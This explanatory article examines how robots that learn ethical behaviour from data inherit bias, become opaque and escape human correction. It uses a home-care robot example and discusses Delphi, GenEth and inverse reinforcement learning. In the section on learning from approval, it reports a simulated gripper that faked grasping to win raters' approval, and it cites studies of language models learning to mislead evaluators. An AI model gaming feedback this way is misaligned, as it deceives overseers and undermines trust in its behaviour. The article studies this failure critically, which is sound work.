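# Risks of robots that learn their rules of behaviour from data: bias, opacity and loss of human control

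## What does it mean for a robot to learn its rules of behaviour from data?

People can write a robot's rules of behaviour into its software. The robot can also learn how to behave from data, which may be records of what people did, demonstrations of a task, or feedback on its own attempts. Machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to make machines behave acceptably towards the people they deal with, and several writers in the field consider learning from data dangerous. The data may carry human bias or leave out important situations, and nobody can read what the robot has learned as a rule. People may then be unable to predict, correct or take responsibility for what the robot does.

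This question hardly arose for a long time. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) contrasted industrial robots, which worked in controlled spaces and met only trained workers, with the service robots then starting to appear in hospitals, museums and homes. A robot among untrained people faces situations that require some judgement about those people, whether or not its makers planned for that.

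### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

The vocabulary of the debate comes from *Artificial Morality* (2005), by Colin Allen, a philosopher, Iva Smit, a consultant trained in psychology, and Wendell Wallach, who works on technology ethics at Yale. The paper sorts strategies for getting machines to act as if they were moral agents into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 machines with some form of ethics in their design, calls this the most influential scheme in the field and uses it too.

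In a top-down approach, people write the robot's rules or principles, and the robot applies them. The principles may come from a moral theory such as utilitarianism, which ranks actions by how much well-being they produce, or from a set of rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being. Tolmeijer and colleagues list predictability as one advantage of this approach. They also warn that people's moral knowledge is seldom precise enough for a machine, so some of it may be lost when they turn it into code.

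In a bottom-up approach, the robot learns how to behave from examples, experience or feedback, without being given the rule. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, describes the goal of such a system as an ideal that the system has yet to discover. His account includes simulated evolution and the moral development of children as well as machine learning. By 2020 the emphasis had moved to machine learning, and Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the approach as one in which a machine learns how to act from enough correctly labelled data.

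A hybrid approach combines written rules with learned behaviour. Allen, Smit and Wallach thought that rules and learning each capture "different aspects of what we commonly consider a sophisticated moral sensibility", and Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, repeat that sophisticated moral machines may need both. A hybrid robot can start with a set of rules and revise them through experience, or it can use fixed rules for some tasks and learned components for others.

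Researchers turned to learning because designers cannot list every option for a machine that moves freely among people, as they can for a simple machine in a narrow setting. Another reason was that the principles philosophers offer often conflict or require endless calculation. More data and computing power then made learning systems successful enough to be worth trying.

### A robot and a thousand refusals

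An invented example is a home-care robot that brings an elderly patient his medicine, which he sometimes refuses. Adults may decline treatment, so the robot should often accept the refusal and leave. But it should call a nurse if the patient refuses out of confusion or cannot safely miss the drug. The robot's makers have 1,000 recorded cases from home visits. Each record describes the situation (the medicine, the time since the last dose, what the patient said, how alert he seemed) and whether the nurse accepted the refusal or stepped in. The makers want the robot to accept the refusals that nurses accepted and to call a nurse for the others.

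Wallach has used the example of a patient who refuses medication. According to Yale Scientific, a student science magazine, he thinks the designers of a simple robot caregiver can anticipate such a refusal and program the right response directly. That holds while the robot perceives little. But if it registers twenty yes-or-no facts about each visit, such as whether the patient has eaten or whether a relative is in the room, those facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, a little over a million. No one will write code for each combination, which is why a designer might have the robot learn from data instead. However, the 1,000 records can cover fewer than one combination in a thousand, and the robot has to extrapolate to the rest.

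The training distribution is the range of situations that the robot's training records are drawn from, and how often each occurs. If all the recorded visits took place in daytime, to patients who live alone, then refusals at night and family quarrels fall outside that distribution.

### How training produces a policy

Training produces a policy, the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does. This function is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts.

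Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations, here 1,000 records of what the nurse did in each situation. Engineers turn each record into numbers and give the policy's weights arbitrary starting values. For each record, the training program computes how probable the policy makes each possible action, then shifts every weight slightly to make the nurse's action more probable. It runs through the records many times, until the policy stops improving. In symbols, if π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, training looks for the weights that maximise the sum of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) over all the records, where sᵢ is the situation in record i and aᵢ is the nurse's action.

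A policy small enough to work out by hand shows how a robot can learn a rule from data. The input x₁ is 1 if the patient seems confused and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the medicine is for the heart and 0 otherwise. The policy computes a score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and calls a nurse with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weights w₁, w₂ and b start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every patient. In the first record, a confused patient refuses a heart drug and the nurse steps in. The program adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 to each weight, so in the same situation the policy would now call a nurse with probability 0.54. In the next record, a lucid patient declines a vitamin tablet and the nurse does not intervene. Both inputs are zero, so only b changes, and it falls back to almost zero. After several thousand such adjustments, the policy's decisions match the nurses' in most of the recorded cases.

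The finished program contains a value for w₁, perhaps 2.3, whose effect depends on the other weights. It does not contain the sentence "call a nurse if the patient is confused", and nobody writes that sentence at any point in this procedure. With three weights, an engineer can still translate the numbers back into words. Networks that process camera images have millions or billions of weights, and a great many of them contribute to any single decision, so engineers can no longer translate them. People in the field call this problem opacity.

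Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The robot improves its policy by trial and error, using a score called reward to measure success. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) describes one common method, in which the robot keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of how much reward action a will bring in the long run if taken in situation s. After each action, the robot moves the estimate towards the reward it received. When choosing an action, it favours the one with the highest estimate. If there are too many situations to list in a table, a neural network supplies the estimates, and what the robot has learned is again stored in weights.

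The home-care records would not be enough for this, because they show what the nurse did but not how the patient fared. The makers would need a simulator, since nobody would let a robot practise on patients, and they would have to write down the rewards. Suppose they deduct 1 point for a needless call to the nurse and 20 points for a harmful missed dose. If p is the probability that missing this dose does harm, calling the nurse loses 1 − p points on average and accepting the refusal loses 20p, so the best policy is to call whenever p exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If the makers deducted 5 points for the harmful missed dose instead, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The choice between 20 and 5 therefore affects how far the robot overrides a patient, but neither threshold appears in the code, and whoever made the choice may have thought of it as tuning. Vishwanath and colleagues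 found that most of the algorithms they reviewed did not specify who decides what counts as right.

Inverse reinforcement learning falls between copying and trial and error. The robot observes an expert, infers the reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, and then acts to maximise that reward.

The newest method is to train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Its makers typically begin with a model already trained on large quantities of images and text, much of it from the web. They then train it on demonstrations in which a person controls a robot remotely. Each demonstration pairs camera images and an instruction with the robot's movements, and the network learns to output similar movements. A final round of training on a smaller set of examples adapts it to one machine or one job. For the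 home-care robot, that set could be the 1,000 cases, provided someone had filmed them and recorded the movements too. The robot's behaviour would then depend on all three sets of data, of which the home-care company collected only the last. The moral choice also becomes harder to locate, because the network has no separate step for deciding whether to respect a refusal. It only outputs movements that take the tray forward or back.

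By late 2026, learned control had spread unevenly and was furthest along in sensing and movement. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, expected most real-world systems to rely on learning or related methods at least at the level of sensors and motors. Vision-language-action models, which Google DeepMind brought to wide attention with RT-2 in 2023, have since extended learned control to multi-step household chores, though mostly in research and demonstrations. Work on learned ethics is far less mature. Vishwanath and colleagues, whose review stops at the beginning of 2024, found a consistent rise in publications from 2020, but many of the systems ran in grid worlds and simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counts as wrong. Only two used even moderately sophisticated simulations. This gap matters because a robot can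 make morally significant choices without ethics software. For example, a robot that delivers pills under a learned policy makes one whenever a patient refuses them.

### Learning a rule, a judge or the action itself

"Learning ethics from data" can refer to three different things, and a risk that is serious for one may be minor for another.

Some systems learn an explicit rule. The best-known is GenEth, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. As Charisi and colleagues describe the method, people give the program cases that each compare two actions, with the more ethical one marked. Whole numbers describe how far each action involves features such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. A technique called inductive logic programming then searches for a principle, expressed in logical form, that fits the marked preferences.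 The program can show which cases support a verdict. Charisi and colleagues give the Andersons' work as an example of machine learning, while Vishwanath and colleagues class GenEth as a hybrid because ethicists supply the judgements and the program produces explicit rules.

Other systems learn to judge actions. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* proposes a machine that learns from data on how people typically behave to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. Such a system evaluates actions proposed by a person or another system. Tolmeijer and colleagues distinguish judging actions from selecting and executing them, and note that some systems select an action but leave a human to carry it out.

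Imitation learning produces a policy that maps a robot's observations directly to actions. The policy need not contain a verdict or a principle, and in a vision-language-action model it usually contains nothing a nurse would recognise as either.

For the home-care robot, these differences affect how people can catch a flaw. Suppose the 1,000 cases come from a district where nurses were short of time and accepted refusals too readily. If the robot has learned an explicit rule, a senior nurse can read it, see that it calls for intervention too rarely, and remove it before the robot enters a home. A learned judge with the same flaw would approve too many refusals, but a person can review its verdicts before the robot acts on them and compare a few hundred with her own. With a learned policy, the robot leaves the room with the tablets without producing a rule or verdict that a person could check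 first. People can test the policy beforehand, in a simulator or under supervision, but they see only how the robot behaves in the situations they thought to try.

Although nobody writes the rule in the bottom-up approach, all three depend on choices that people made before training began. Someone decided that the records should include the patient's alertness but not, say, his religion. Charisi and colleagues argue that every choice of relevant features is to some extent a choice of moral theory. For example, designing a system to register only the consequences of actions excludes motives.

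### The charge

The case against robots of this kind is spread over many authors, who stress different parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. What a robot does after training reflects the data from which it learned.
2. Those data are biased or incomplete.
3. People cannot read what the robot has learned.
4. So they cannot reliably foresee what it will do, or correct it in time.
5. So people should not trust such robots with morally weighty choices.

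A choice is morally weighty here if a mistake can damage someone's health, take away their freedom or kill them. A robot makes such a choice when it accepts a person's refusal to take a heart drug, but not when it declines to vacuum under the bed.

The first two claims concern where the behaviour comes from. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that the machine may learn the wrong rules, or may fail to extrapolate reliably to cases that its training data did not reflect. The hurried nurses illustrate the first problem and the night-time refusals the second. Vishwanath and colleagues add that the people who supply the judgements have their own biases, which an application then spreads to thousands of users.

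Bad data would be an ordinary engineering problem if people could read what a robot has learned from it. Critics claim that they cannot, so a fault in the weights may go unnoticed until the robot acts on it. Charisi and colleagues describe the learned solution as a black box. It succeeds most of the time, but it is unclear whether it will succeed in a given case, or why training produced that solution and no other. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* gives two reasons for preferring written principles: they make a machine's behaviour easier to predict and its decisions easier to scrutinise.

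Machines were hard to predict before the current wave of machine learning. Allen and colleagues wrote in 2006 that engineers commonly cannot tell how a system will act in a new situation, and they attributed this to modular construction, in which separate teams build the parts and no one understands the whole. Critics of learned behaviour have to make the stronger claim that training adds a kind of unpredictability that better documentation would not fix.

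The conclusion also requires a judgement about acceptable risk, which no experiment can supply. Even if people cannot foresee or correct a robot's behaviour, whether they should keep it away from weighty choices depends on who would otherwise make them. Charisi and colleagues come close to that judgement when they write that black-box methods are likely to be unsuitable for critical systems. They apply this even where the ethical component consists of written rules and only the lower-level parts, such as those that recognise objects, have learned from data. On that view, the home-care robot would be suspect if it used a trained network to decide whether a patient looked confused, even if a hospital's ethics committee had written its entire policy on refusals.

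## Can a robot learn what is right from records of what people do or say?

The case against learned robot behaviour starts from the claim that a robot reflects its data. Even complete, accurate data would only record what people think, do or like, and people can be wrong about what is right. The makers of the home-care robot could ask nurses what should happen in each of the 1,000 cases, copy what the nurses did, or let nurses rate the robot's attempts. The robot would then learn the nurses' judgements, conduct or approval, respectively, and each can differ from what is right in a different way.

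### A principle from ethicists' judgements

GenEth, the Andersons' program, learns an explicit rule from data supplied by ethicists. It looks for a rule that covers every case in which the ethicists preferred an action and no case in which they rejected it. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) point out in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* that the rule can also decide situations the ethicists never considered.

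A simplified example, in which a patient refuses medicine, shows how the search works. In each case, the robot can either call a nurse or accept the refusal. The number h measures how much harm the call would prevent, from 0 to 4. The number a measures the call's effect on the patient's autonomy. It is −2 if the call overrides a clear-headed choice, and −1 if the patient is confused, so that the choice is only partly his own.

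| Case | h | a | Ethicists prefer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid patient refuses a vitamin | 0 | −2 | accept |
| Confused patient refuses a vitamin | 0 | −1 | accept |
| Lucid patient refuses a heart drug | 3 | −2 | accept |
| Confused patient refuses a heart drug | 3 | −1 | call |

The program starts with the most general rule, "always call the nurse", which is wrong in three of the four cases. Adding the condition h ≥ 1 excludes the two vitamin cases, and adding a ≥ −1 excludes the lucid heart patient. The finished rule is to call the nurse if this prevents some harm and the patient's choice is not fully his own. If the ethicists then add a lucid patient who will die within the hour without the drug (h = 4, a = −2), and want the nurse called, the program keeps its rule and adds that the nurse should also be called whenever h ≥ 4.

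The first four cases would fit h ≥ 2 or h ≥ 3 just as well as h ≥ 1. A nurse who reads the rule can notice that the ethicists never considered mild harm, and ask them to consider it. However, Chaput and colleagues caution that people can understand such a rule only if it has few terms and those terms are clear.

The method still depends on people settling the hard questions first. Someone had to decide that confusion moves a from −2 to −1, and the robot must be able to tell when a patient is confused. The ethicists must also agree, because no rule of this form can satisfy two who give opposite verdicts on the same case. Some writers conclude that a machine should not act by itself where there is no consensus, but Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that declining to act is also a moral decision. A robot that calls the nurse whenever ethicists disagree is doing what those who would override the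 patient recommend.

### Delphi and the verdicts of the crowd

Delphi, a language model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, learned from far more judgements, made by people without training in ethics. Its developers, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, chose this approach partly on moral grounds. They argue in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) that humanity has not agreed on general principles, so scientists who built one into a machine would be imposing their own values. They took their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to collect many people's judgements about particular cases and look for the patterns behind them.

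The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, hold 1.7 million examples. More than half come from a collection whose compilers took situations from an advice column, short stories and two Reddit forums, one of them for people asking whether they have behaved badly. Paid online workers wrote rules of thumb about these situations, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. The number of independent human judgements is well below 1.7 million, because Jiang and colleagues also reworded statements as questions, combined actions with different contexts and added negated versions of the rules. They then took a network with 11 billion weights, already trained on common-sense questions, and trained it to output a verdict on a described situation.

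Most members of a panel of three online workers found 92.8 per cent of Delphi's verdicts plausible on examples held back from training, and 93.0 per cent on a separate test set. GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2020, reached 82.8 per cent after seeing 30 examples. Jiang and colleagues also report 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 without examples, but this figure comes from an automatic comparison of labels and is not comparable with the 92.8 per cent. On that automatic measure, GPT-3 scored 52.3 per cent for open questions and 68.1 per cent for yes-or-no statements, while Delphi scored 93.5 and 98.0 per cent.

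Delphi scored 80.4 per cent when it had to sort actions into good, bad and up to the individual, and 93.5 per cent when "good" and "up to the individual" counted as one answer. The lower score probably matters more for a robot, since it has to know whether people want something done or merely allow it.

The model's judgements changed with context, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden words. It labelled ignoring a friend's phone call rude, but reasonable after a fight with that friend. The researchers also wrote 259 situations by hand, adding context step by step. The model was right in 88.7 per cent of them, and GPT-3 in at most 75.4 per cent.

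Delphi made some strange mistakes despite its high scores. It accepted drum practice at noon and at 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It condemned torturing a cat in secret, yet found the same act okay "if others don't see it". It also accepted genocide if it creates jobs. Jiang and colleagues attribute some of these errors to innocuous phrases that usually accompany good actions and can change the verdict. A person who understood why genocide is wrong would not approve of it for creating jobs. A 93 per cent score is therefore a poor guide to how bad the other 7 per cent of judgements will be for a robot that meets thousands of refusals.

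### Can a poll tell a robot what it ought to do?

Better training might remove the drumming and genocide errors, but in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) object to the whole project. Even a perfectly trained model, they point out, would give the same distribution of answers as a poll of the people behind the data. Most of those whose background is known were white and lived in the United States. Many of the answers were also not moral judgements. For example, Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unhealthy rather than unethical.

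*Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi with standard morality questionnaires, and its answers tended to match the moral principles associated with the groups that labelled its training data. Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, accept that it mainly reflects the 21st-century United States. By the time their work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, they described Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgements of US participants.

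The critics would still object if the data represented all of humanity perfectly. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They see ethics as a continuing public argument in which people come to reject norms that most once accepted, so the average opinion at one moment cannot stand in for it. And although Delphi's makers present it as a description of people's views, the answer "it's wrong" is a judgment about what ought not to happen.

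Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that readers can treat Delphi's output like that of the World Values Survey, which has reported the moral views of thousands of people since 1981 without endorsing them. They oppose using Delphi as a moral authority.

This reply is reasonable for a research instrument, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to build a robot. If the robot treats "it's okay" as permission to leave, it is using a survey result as a rule of conduct. In their own experiments, the researchers already used Delphi's verdicts as a standard that another system had to meet. They let Delphi choose between sentences that a story-writing model proposed, and so decide what the characters did next. Other researchers used Delphi to steer software agents in text-based games towards social norms.

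Talat and colleagues also argue that a survey should contain conflicting judgements, but that averaging cannot turn them into a single moral standard. Jiang and colleagues call this a philosophical mistake. Moral philosophers routinely begin with contradictory intuitions and end with consistent principles. They use a method known as reflective equilibrium, revising their principles in light of cases, and their view of cases in light of principles, until the two agree.

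Contradictory starting points are no obstacle in principle, but the method works by revising them, and Delphi's training does not include that step. Without it, things can go wrong. Suppose three nurses agree that the robot may accept a refusal only if the patient understands it and the drug can be delayed.

| | Patient understands? | Drug can wait? | Accept refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | yes | yes | yes |
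| Nurse B | yes | no | no |
| Nurse C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each nurse's answers are consistent, a majority agrees that each condition for accepting the refusal is met, and a majority still rejects the refusal. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A model that learned the majority answer to each question perfectly would learn the contradiction too, and only someone who went back to the reasons could resolve it. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies in the way these theories require. They also follow the later Rawls, who wanted general principles of justice to correct what people happen to believe, and they expect machines to need both the principles and the beliefs.

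A robot faces a further difficulty because, unlike Delphi, it does not receive its situations in words. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2016) in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted in virtual reality than when they read a text. Nurses may likewise give answers to a questionnaire about refusals that they would not act on at the bedside, which is a reason to record what they do.

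### Learning from what people do

An old objection to learning ethics from conduct comes from David Hume, who observed in 1739 that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The fact that nurses accept most refusals of vitamins does not imply that a robot ought to accept them. That conclusion needs another premise, such as "the robot ought to do what nurses do".

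That premise may be sensible, since nurses have training and experience and answer for their decisions. But it is a moral premise, and it comes from the robot's makers. Hume's point therefore allows a robot to learn from conduct, provided someone vouches for the people it copies and for the situations in which it copies them. Judgements need the same kind of backing, although a nurse who is asked what is right at least tries to answer that question, while what she does on a ward also depends on haste, habit and how near she is to the end of her shift.

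In a method by Wu and Lin (2018), a learning agent receives one reward for doing its task and another that depends on how far its behaviour differs from that of an average human in a dataset. Designers can reuse the second reward for many tasks, but Chaput and colleagues question how ethical such a dataset is, since people drive too fast and sometimes act out of spite. A car that learned from drivers who roll through stop signs at walking pace would do the same, even though no engineer had written code that allows it.

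A robot cannot separate what people want from their mistakes by observing behaviour alone, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. This limits inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward behind an expert's behaviour.

In this argument, behaviour results from two unknowns: a person's preferences, described by a reward function R, and their way of turning preferences into actions, called a planner, p. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and many pairs of p and R give the same π. For example, a nurse who always does the best thing for her patients behaves exactly like one who wants the worst for them but always picks the wrong means, or one who has no preferences and simply happens to act this way. More observations do not help, because all three explanations predict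 the same actions in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists normally do, does not solve the problem either, because some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. "The nurse wants nothing and does π", where π is a description of her behaviour, is barely longer than π itself, whereas a realistic account of what nurses value and when they make mistakes is long.

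The ambiguity matters even if the robot considers only sensible explanations. Suppose a nurse steps in only when the risk of harm exceeds 1/6. She may consider a harmful missed dose five times as bad as a needless call, and judge risks correctly. Or she may consider it twenty times as bad, which should make her step in at 1/21, but underestimate every risk by a factor of 3.5. Her records would be the same either way. At a risk of 10 per cent, a robot that inferred the first explanation would accept a refusal, while one that inferred the second would call for help.

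People work out each other's preferences every day, so the result cannot mean that the task is hopeless. They succeed because they make assumptions about how human beings err, such as that tired people miss things or that hardly anyone wants the opposite of what they pursue. The robot's makers could supply such assumptions, or ask the nurse which of her decisions she regrets. But then the robot no longer learns values from conduct alone, and a wrong assumption about error leads it to infer the wrong values. Plain imitation does not avoid the difficulty, because it copies π, mistakes included.

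Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz had argued a year earlier, in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), that a reward inferred from behaviour is the wrong form for norms. Norms often concern time. Whether the robot may accept a refusal can depend on whether anyone explained the risk to the patient yesterday, and a reward based only on the present situation does not account for this. Norms also cover what would be wrong in cases that never arise. None of the 1,000 records shows a nurse forcing a tablet into a patient's mouth, but this could be because nurses consider it forbidden or because they never needed to do it. The paper concludes that a machine should represent its norms explicitly, within a design that also learns.

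The objection about time is the weaker of the two, because engineers can give a policy a memory of earlier events if they know which events matter. The objection about cases that never arise is much harder to answer. If everyone avoids an action, the records contain no examples of it, so somebody has to tell the robot that it is a mistake.

### Learning from what people approve

A robot can also learn from people's reactions to its own attempts. In the usual method, a rater watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. A separate neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score r. The probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B is assumed to be 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so if raters choose A three times out of four, A's score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. The robot then practises by reinforcement learning, with the predicted score as its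 reward.

This method has a clear advantage over copying because the rater can recognise a good result without being able to produce it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach simulated robots, and one of their experiments became a standard example of how the method can fail. A simulated gripper that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping. The raters approved, so the score went up. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

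Training reinforced whatever movement earned approval, and from that camera angle a false grasp earned as much as a real one, so the gripper fooled people without meaning to. Later work found that the problem extends well beyond one badly placed camera. Lang and colleagues proved in 2024, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, that if raters see only part of what happens, training on their approval can favour behaviour that looks better than it is. In the same year Wen and colleagues reported, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that this kind of training made a language model's answers more convincing to people who checked them in limited time, but not more often correct. That second result concerns text, and the size of the effect in physical robots is an open question, but the same mechanism can operate wherever raters can be mistaken.

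Better cameras help with hidden failures, but not when the rater sees everything and still prefers the wrong behaviour. Suppose patients rate the home-care robot after each visit. Most will prefer a robot that goes away when told to, including confused patients who need the nurse. Every rating would be honest, but the robot would learn to please patients even when they need help.

### Children, and better examples

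Children also learn morality from examples, long before anyone teaches them a principle. *Ethical behavior in humans and machines* (Hagendorff, 2020) draws on developmental psychology, which treats moral maturity largely as a product of social surroundings, some helpful and some harmful. If good surroundings make people decent, a robot trained on good data might also learn to behave decently.

The comparison with children shows that examples can teach morality, but it gives much weaker support to the methods used to train robots. A child hears reasons along with the examples, asks why, knows what it is like to be hurt, and may later reject what his parents did. Imitation learning gives the robot pairs of situations and actions, and its scoring counts any departure from the record as an error, even where the recorded nurse was wrong. Children are also not allowed to make decisions such as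 whether a patient can skip a heart drug while they are still learning.

Some critics go further and argue that no machine could cross this gap. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) starts from Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. He argues that a machine that infers its moral principles from data cannot guarantee that it will always reach a decision, so it is not a moral agent. This is not a strong objection to the robots at issue here. Humans cannot guarantee that they will reach a decision either, and a typical policy network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps and then outputs a movement. The worry with these robots is whether the movement is right.

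Hagendorff proposes that machine-learning engineers train their systems only on records of the people most competent or "morally versed" for the task. He writes that engineers check data for errors, gaps and consistency, but not for the moral quality of the behaviour recorded. Many also assume that more data are always better. For the home-care robot, his proposal could mean keeping only cases that two senior nurses have reviewed and approved.

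Selecting the data in this way is a good answer to the complaint that people speed and act from spite, and it would remove much of what the hurried nurses did. It also meets Hume's objection by openly stating the missing premise, that the robot ought to do what these nurses did in these cases. But then the moral standard comes from whoever selects the data. Hagendorff would identify suitable people partly by traits such as education, personality and moral maturity. He acknowledges that ranking human beings provokes strong moral resistance, and suggests ranking types of behaviour instead. This is safer, because well-educated people also roll through stop signs, and filtering by social background could present one class's habits as ethics.

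Selecting records also leaves the robot with fewer examples. Hagendorff expects little loss of performance because data are abundant, but visits to patients supply less data than web traffic does. If the senior nurses approve 400 of the 1,000 records, the robot has one example for roughly every 2,600 combinations of its twenty yes-or-no facts, instead of one for every 1,050. Someone must also read the records. Chaput and colleagues want a regulator, an ethicist or a concerned citizen to examine the data, but admit that this is tedious, and daunting at the scale that deep learning requires. They add that a society's norms change, and that the makers would then need new data and a new round of training. In a simulation of neighbours sharing electricity, their own algorithms adapt to a changed reward without starting afresh, but people still have to decide on the new reward.

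Delphi provides some evidence that choosing data with a moral aim can work. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the model granted 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to 213 groups of people, and found that it did not in 1.3 per cent of the combinations. They then picked about 78,000 questions that the public had put to Delphi, many about gender, race or religion, and had workers correct the answers. After retraining with these corrections, the failures fell to 0.68 per cent, with no loss of accuracy elsewhere. The workers' verdicts were still bottom-up, but the researchers had chosen the topics and judged failures against a written declaration.

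## How does bias in training data become biased behaviour?

A robot can learn from carefully chosen records and still serve some patients much worse than others. "Biased data" refers to several faults, and fixing one may not fix another. One group of people may be rare in the records. The people who made the recorded decisions may have been unfair. A feature that looks harmless may indicate which group a person belongs to. Once the robot is at work, its own actions produce the data for its next round of training.

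### When one group is rare

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 home-care cases come from patients in group A and 100 from group B. Group B might be people who speak little of the local language and often refuse a tablet because they misunderstand what it is for. In group A, 10 per cent of the patients who refused needed a nurse, and in group B 60 per cent did. Every record is correct, but the robot's inputs don't distinguish the groups or show who needs help, so the robot has to treat all refusals alike.

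| Policy | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 90 (10%) | 60 (60%) | 150 (15%) |
| Always call a nurse | 810 (90%) | 40 (40%) | 850 (85%) |
| Accept for A, call for B | 90 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 130 (13%) |

Training to minimise the number of errors produces a robot that always accepts. It is right in 85 per cent of all cases but wrong in 60 per cent of group B's, and each of those errors leaves a patient without the nurse he needed. The makers might never notice. As the last row of the table shows, adding a feature that identified group B would lower the total error rate only from 15 to 13 per cent, so a team that watches the total has little reason to look for one.

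As long as the robot cannot tell who needs help, protecting one group makes the other worse off, even if a missed patient counts as worse than a needless call. With the earlier deduction of 5 points for a harmful missed dose, the robot calls a nurse if the risk exceeds 17 per cent. The average risk is 15 per cent, so it still accepts every refusal. With a deduction of 20 points, it calls a nurse for everyone, and 810 patients in group A are sent one needlessly and against their wishes.

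Having few cases from group B does harm even if the robot can recognise the group, because the robot has less to learn from. Five yes-or-no facts divide patients into 32 kinds. If the cases were spread evenly across these kinds, the robot would have about 28 examples of each from group A and three from group B.

Robots can also perceive some groups of people less well. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, cite audits in which the software that detects people for social robots was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. Hearing may be the bigger problem for a robot that has to understand a refusal. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models that process text, images, sound and video. The gaps between groups were fairly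 small for images and video, but accuracy on speech differed widely by the speaker's age, gender and language. The tests did not establish that scarce data caused these gaps.

### When the recorded decisions were unfair

Now suppose the records come from the hurried nurses. Sixty of the 100 patients in group B needed help, but the nurses helped only 20 of them. The makers set aside a fifth of the records for testing. These include 20 patients from group B, of whom 12 needed help and four received it.

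A robot that has perfectly copied the nurses agrees with all 20 records and scores 100 per cent, although it leaves eight of the 12 without help. A better robot, which called a nurse for all 12, would disagree with the records eight times and score 60 per cent, so anyone who chose between the two by this test would pick the worse one.

A larger test does not help, since the extra records come from the same hurried nurses. Scoring each group separately does not help either, because the copying robot scores 100 per cent in both. Comparing how often the nurses stepped in would also mislead. They did so for 20 per cent of group B and, if they treated group A correctly, for 10 per cent of group A, which makes it look as if they paid group B extra attention. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) distinguishes action fairness, which means choosing similar actions for different groups, from outcome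 fairness, which concerns the resulting benefits and harms. Here, equal actions would make group B's outcomes even worse.

The fault can be detected only with information from outside the records, such as the patient's health the next day or a second nurse's opinion. Hagendorff's proposal would require a review by senior nurses, which could provide this outside check unless they share the habit.

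Records of human driving probably contain racial bias. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins found in 2015 that American drivers were less likely to stop for Black pedestrians, who waited 32 per cent longer to cross than white pedestrians. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues cite this result as their reason for testing driving models in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026). A car that learned to copy such drivers would pass a test that compared its behaviour with more recordings of them.

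### When a harmless feature stands in for the group

The robot can often infer a patient's group from other information, even if the group is deleted from the records as a precaution. Suppose 90 patients from group A and 90 from group B live in the north of the town. Of the other 820 patients, who live elsewhere, only ten are from group B. The robot knows where each patient lives and can now see whether he is confused, which in this example means he needs a nurse. The hurried nurses helped every confused patient in group A but only a third of those in group B, wherever they lived.

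In the north, the records then contain 63 confused patients, and a nurse stepped in for 27, or 43 per cent. Elsewhere, nurses stepped in for 83 out of 87, or 95 per cent. A robot that takes the more common action in each district never calls a nurse for confused patients in the north and always calls one elsewhere. It helps six of the 60 group B patients who need help, whereas the nurses helped 20. The robot never received information about groups, yet it is more unfair than the nurses it copied because it turned their tendency into a fixed rule.

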